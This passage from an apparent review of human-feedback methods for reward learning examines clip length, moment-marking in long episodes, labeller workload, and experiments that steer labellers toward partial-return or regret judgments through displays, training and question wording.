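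The rating guide helps explain why 50-step clips were too short. It ranked several hops in a row above a single hop, and a 0.4-second clip leaves little time for even one. For Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, 50 steps were enough because they covered the entire episode.

A Hopper clip ended early if the robot fell, and the team notes that longer clips usually showed better behaviour. A participant could therefore have given fairly sensible ratings just by noticing which clips ended soonest.

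Eight people took part, rating 159 clips for Reacher, 115 for Hopper, or both. They saw one clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked and could skip it if they were unsure. Afterwards, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Overall workload averaged 2.05, mental demand 2.29 and feeling hurried 1.71.

These scores are low, but they come from only five people, because the team introduced the questionnaire after the first three participants had finished. The published averages for the individual questions are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven responses, so some of the five probably filled it in once for each robot. Nobody in the study compared pairs, so the scores can't show whether rating single clips is less work, though the paper cites White and colleagues (2024) for the claim that it is.

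### Marking moments in a five-minute episode

Eight-second clips are short enough to watch twice, but the episodes in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) lasted five minutes. In each episode, a person gave an agent instructions in a simulated house. The person might ask the agent to put a toy duck on a shelf, then ask how many beds there were. The team found it difficult to compare two episodes because they had so little in common. Starting both from the same state doesn't help for long, because the conversations soon diverge.

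The team asked people to mark moments within whole episodes instead of cutting the episodes into clips. Annotators moved through a recording with the mouse and clicked wherever the agent made progress towards its current instruction or went wrong. They made 14 marks per episode on average, one for every 21 seconds of footage, and about 5.1 million marks in total.

The program treats each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A neural network gives every moment $t$ a score $U_t$, based on everything that has happened so far. For two moments with only positive marks between them, the later one should have the higher score:

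$$P(t_2 \succ t_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})}}, \qquad r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

If there are only negative marks between two moments, the earlier moment should have the higher score. If there are no marks between them, training keeps the two scores close. If the marks are mixed, the program ignores the pair. The agent's reward at each step, $r_t$, is the change in score.

Suppose a robot puts a plate in the rack at 10 seconds and knocks over a glass at 20. An annotator marks the first event as progress and the second as a mistake, so the score should rise after the first and fall after the second. A single choice between two clips couldn't show that knocking over the glass was bad. If the score also falls each time the robot backs away from the plate, the robot can't gain much by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

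But the marks don't show whether the plate was worth the glass. Only a pair of moments with both marks between them could show this, and the program discards such pairs. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats every mark as equally important.

People then gave the trained agent new instructions in live five-minute sessions and judged it successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human players. It did significantly better than an agent trained only to imitate people, and it succeeded about twice as often in an automatic test of putting one object next to another. Gains were smaller for answering questions. Marking worked, but the team didn't train an agent on comparisons of short clips from the same episodes, so the results don't show whether marking works better than cutting episodes into clips.

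The method also depends on annotators recognising progress. The instructions were to mark a mistake if the agent wandered into the wrong room. If the agent has to fetch a tool from that room first, an annotator may mark the detour as a mistake, and the agent may learn to avoid it. Abramson and colleagues warn that this could make agents short-sighted. They say that judging longer stretches would help but would also make feedback scarcer.

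A search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no later study that uses the method. *PREDILECT* (2024) has a related aim but starts from a chosen segment. Labellers explain their choice in words, and a program uses the explanation to find the good and bad stretches. For example, if a labeller says the robot got too close to people, the program can look for the moment when it was closest.

Automatic evaluators could in principle take over the marking, but they are poor at detecting failures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested whether evaluators' progress scores rise and fall with the state of the task, and found that none tracked the falls reliably. One of them, ProcVLM-2B, detected 47% of the falls, and only 13% of the falls it reported were real. An object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

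### The missing experiment

Labellers spend part of their time waiting. In *RIME* (2024), five people labelled Hopper clips while the robot was training. Each spent about 5 minutes labelling, but the session took about 20 because they had to wait for new clips. In a setup like this, shortening the clips can save each person at most a few minutes.

An experiment could settle how long clips should be by randomly assigning labellers to different clip lengths, cutting all the clips from the same recordings, and measuring the labellers' accuracy, agreement and speed. Two searches of preprints found no such study, but one may exist because the searches didn't separately cover journals and conference proceedings.

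The closest evidence is a survey in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) of people who labelled every action of a game-playing agent at a fixed pace. Of those who had 1.5 seconds per action, 64% expected to be less accurate with 1 second, and 69% expected more mental strain. Of those who had 1 second, 52% expected to be less accurate with half a second. Most participants put the ideal interval at 1.5 to 3 seconds or more. The accuracy and strain figures are participants' predictions about themselves, and the survey covered the time allowed for each answer, not the amount of behaviour shown.

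The experiment would need roughly 350 answers at each length to tell a 6% error rate from a 12% one, or only about 70 minutes of labelling at the pace of the plain interface in the FARPLS study. The real number of answers would be somewhat higher because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. Short clips may do well if the correct answer is the clip with more reward in it, because there is little to remember. They will do worse if the correct answer is the clip from the better run, because a short clip can show a bad moment from a good run.

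## Changing the instructions and the display while keeping the clips

Whether an answer counts as an error depends on which question the labeller was answering. In the delivery study, people judged three-step clips partly by where the van was heading, while most reward-learning programs assume that people add up the rewards inside the clip. One remedy is to change the program's preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to change how people answer, keeping the model and the clips the same.

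Suppose two clips start in the same cell, ten moves from the destination on white road. In clip A, the van drives three moves towards the destination and loses 3 points. In clip B, it drives three moves away but picks up a coin on the last one, so it loses only 2. The van in clip A can still finish with 41 points in total, and the van in clip B with 36. A labeller should pick clip B when judging events and clip A when judging decisions.

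The team tried to get each kind of answer by showing labellers the relevant number, training them to work it out, and rewording the question. The table shows how often answers matched the intended rule. The last column compares reward functions learned with the matching preference model. "Better" means these reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. The team judged this from plotted curves, without a statistical test.

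| What changed | Intended rule | Match in control group | Match after the change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown beside each clip | Partial return | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Number shown beside each clip | Regret | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 69% | 75% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60% | 86% | Better |
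| Training, then a new task | Regret | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 70% | 69% | Better |

### Showing the number

The display experiment followed the 2022 procedure, with Mechanical Turk workers and clips that mostly started in different cells. While labelling, one group saw each clip's score broken down into its parts. Another saw the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between the two, called the regret. The control group saw only the clips. Nobody told the labellers to use the numbers, and all three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?"

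In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 64 people in the score group, 65 in the regret group and 50 in the control group. The 2026 version gives 39, 43 and 42, because it includes only the first of two rounds of labelling.

Both displays had a large effect (p < 0.01), although about a quarter of the answers still didn't match the number on the screen. The regret display also subtracted all of a van's head start, whereas unaided labellers in the 2022 data corrected for only about half of it.

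However, the groups saw different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 21% of the control group's answers, 46% of the score group's and 41% of the regret group's. The partial-return model needs such pairs to learn whether moving is good or bad, so the better rewards learned from the score group may be due as much to the pairs as to the display. The mix may also have raised that group's match rate, since a van that arrives and earns 50 points is an easy choice for anyone judging by score. The regret model doesn't need these pairs, so its improvement is easier to attribute to the display.

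The team presents the display as a proof of concept. Calculating either number requires the true reward function, and anyone who had that function would not need labellers.

### Training people to use a rule

For the training experiment, the team recruited people through Prolific, another marketplace for paid studies, and kept ten in each group. Both clips in a pair now started in the same cell. Each group labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person, so the mix of pairs could not differ between groups.

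One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the partial return. The other learned to add this score to the most the van could still earn, giving the "biggest possible final score". When two clips share a start, comparing their biggest possible final scores gives the same answer as comparing their regrets.

People in both groups labelled six practice pairs without guidance, then learned the rule from a worked example and labelled six more with feedback. Next they learned what to avoid; the score group, for example, learned not to pick a van because it looked likely to do well later. After six final practice pairs, they started on the real ones. The control group learned what the score meant but not how to choose between clips. Judging by what the team paid, training lengthened a session from about 15 minutes to 30. That is a lot of added time for 50 answers, but not for labellers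 who will work for several hours.

Each trained group followed its rule significantly more often than the control group did (p < 0.01). The tests treat the answers as independent, although only ten people in each group gave them. The trained groups also got a different final question from the control group. The score group had to say which path had the highest score so far, while the control group had to say which path they preferred, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of wording.

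The labels from the score group fitted the partial-return model much better than the control group's, yet the program learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the choice of clips. They had generated most of the clips from random moves, which probably produced too few early arrivals at the destination. When they added 50 pairs in which one van arrived early, and had a program label them using the true reward function, the partial-return model learned good rewards much more often. This tests their explanation but doesn't show how human labels for those pairs would affect learning.

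With larger training sets, the partial-return model learned best from people trained to judge by regret. The numbers a program learns from such labels can measure how good each action is, so labels that match the model more closely do not guarantee a better agent.

#### Carrying the rule to a new task

In practice, labellers would have to train on a task with known rewards and then judge a different one. To test this, the team trained people on the delivery task and had them label clips of a spaceship flying to Earth. An ordinary move lost 5 points instead of 1, and the worst ending lost 100 instead of 50. Each group again had ten people.

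Training people on the partial-return rule raised matches from 60% to 86%, but regret training had no effect on the labels. The team attributes the lack of effect to fatigue. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They also rated themselves as worse at calculating the number they were trained to use.

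A rating of 2.4 is near the easy end, so exhaustion seems an incomplete explanation. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, and none of the team's methods raised that figure above 76% in any experiment, so there may have been little room for improvement. The team also suggests teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since they do this fairly well without arithmetic.

The regret model learned better rewards from the group trained on regret than from the control group. But the labels fitted regret no better than before, so the improvement needs another explanation. With ten people per group, it may be due to chance.

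### Changing only the question

The wording experiment used the training experiment's map, its way of choosing pairs and its control procedure. Each group had nine people, because the team couldn't find a tenth for one group who passed the comprehension test. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other two groups answered one of these:

- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", intended to produce judgments of partial return.
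- "Which path reflects better decision-making?", intended to produce judgments of regret.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return from 55% to 65% (p < 0.05). In groups this small, three people who each changed by about 30 percentage points would account for the whole difference. Whichever question they were asked, people still took into account where the van was at the end of the clip.

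Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. The share of answers that matched regret fell by about one percentage point. A second measure, based on the probabilities the model assigns to people's answers, moved slightly in the intended direction, but the change could easily be chance (p = 0.69). The paper's summary says both measures trended in the intended direction, which is wrong for the first.

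The team repeated the test with ten people per group on the map with random tunnels, where a good decision can turn out badly. The question about decision-making was again meant to make people judge by regret, this time ignoring luck, but the match with regret fell from 66% to 61%. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, including by luck. The match with that rule rose only from 68% to 69%. None of these changes was statistically significant.

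However, the "start with" question did bring answers significantly closer to regret by the probability-based measure, which it wasn't designed to do. Designers evidently can't predict a question's effect from how it sounds and need to test it on labellers first. The researchers had chosen their delivery-task questions by voting among themselves. They did not choose "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which is a more direct instruction to ignore the future and might have worked better than "immediate outcomes".

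### Choosing clips to fit the question

These experiments show that a three-step clip has no single correct label. In the opening example, clip B is better judged by events, but clip A is better judged by decisions. A program that assumes a different rule from the one a person used will misinterpret even a careful answer. The designer has to choose the rule before choosing the clips, because each rule requires different things of the clips.

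Labellers can judge events only if the events that matter happen inside the clip. The dataset also needs some clips that end early. Labellers seem to need practice too, because they look ahead by default and a change of wording only partly corrected this. The 2017 contractors were likewise told to judge only what they saw, but nobody measured how closely they followed the rule.

Clips can be shorter if labellers are asked to judge decisions, but the labellers must know the task well enough to foresee what follows. Starting both clips from the same state also helps, because labellers don't have to correct for a head start. The subjects in the delivery task had driven the van themselves before labelling. A contractor who has never seen a particular robot may need a longer clip to judge its decisions.

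A designer could also ask both questions about the same pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different rules, because each set contains information the other lacks. With clips A and B, judging the events would show that a coin is worth having, and judging the decisions would show that it isn't worth driving the wrong way to get one. The second question would take some extra time to answer but require no extra footage. Nobody has yet tested whether answering one question influences the answer to the other.

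### A total above each clip

In the human test in *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared 50-step clips of a robot arm opening a window. The interface played the two clips side by side and displayed each clip's total reward above it to help with pairs that a volunteer found hard to choose between. Volunteers chose with the arrow keys and were asked to avoid ties.

When the clip with the higher total reward looked clumsy, most volunteers still preferred the other one. *Residual Reward Models* presents this as evidence that the display doesn't make people choose by reward alone.

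It does show that people can overrule a number, but it can't show how often they follow one, because it used only one kind of comparison. The delivery experiment gives a better idea because it had a control group. Displaying the score raised agreement with it from 49% to 75%, without any instruction to use it. Both findings are consistent with people judging by what they see when the difference is obvious and relying on the number when it isn't.

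If so, the display influences close pairs most. A window-opening clip can earn up to 500 points, so two totals will almost never be exactly equal, and the screen shows a winner even when no person could see a difference. A volunteer who has been asked not to declare a tie has good reason to choose the clip shown as the winner. The program then records that choice as a human preference, although the label comes from the true reward function, as a simulated labeller's would.

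Displaying the reward totals weakens the study as a test of learning from people. The volunteers gave 400 answers, and the residual method learned faster from them than PEBBLE did. Both methods may have benefited from the displayed totals, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results don't show how well the method would work without a known reward to display. A second group of volunteers who didn't see the totals would have shown how much the totals mattered. Alternatively, the interface could have revealed the totals only after a first answer and recorded whether the volunteer changed it.

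### Steering or eliciting

If a number on the screen or about 15 minutes of training can change people's answers, the answers may reflect the interface more than what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broad version of this objection about the ratings used to train language models. They argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question, and that a program then learns the effects of the questionnaire as if they were human values.

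In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect shows that results depend on which raters are included, but it isn't evidence that an interface changed any rater's judgment.

The training experiment gives the objection some direct support. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. Many people taught partial return were applying a rule they thought was wrong in a good share of cases, so it would be misleading to read their labels as sincere preferences.

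Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. A person who wants the van to earn as much as possible can truthfully say that clip B has scored more so far and that clip A shows better driving. Neither answer changes the person's goal, and a program given the question can infer that goal from either one. The researchers also regard collecting preferences as survey design, in which every interface influences the answers. On that view, "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral, because it leaves each labeller to choose a rule and the program has to guess which one they chose.

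Some of the effect may have come from the training and displays teaching people the rewards better. The group trained on regret also fitted the partial-return model somewhat better than the control group did, and the team had to exclude only 1 of 11 people in the regret group for poor understanding or inattention, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The team accepts this possibility but expects the contribution to be small. It argues that people who understand the rewards better should fit both preference models better, whereas each group fitted its own model best.

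The reply is convincing for the delivery task because the researchers gave everyone the goal, but for the same reason the experiments couldn't have detected a change of goal. Someone who hasn't decided how careful a household robot should be might take a displayed score as advice about what to want. Researchers could test this by collecting both kinds of label from people with goals of their own, learning a reward function from each, and checking whether the two lead to the same behaviour. If the behaviour differs, either the framing has changed something besides the form of the answer or people haven't followed the rules.

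Even if steering is harmless, designers can steer people towards the wrong rule. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A labeller who assumes perfect driving will prefer the short road, but a car that copies the route imperfectly may go over the edge. In a simplified version with equal gains and losses, the safe option is better if the trained agent would lose more than half the time after taking the risky one. The "biggest possible final score" rule assumes perfect driving after the clip, so people trained to use it would choose the cliff road. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that labellers often do better to assume an imperfect agent. They also suggest influencing labellers, but by giving them an accurate idea of what the agent will be able to do.
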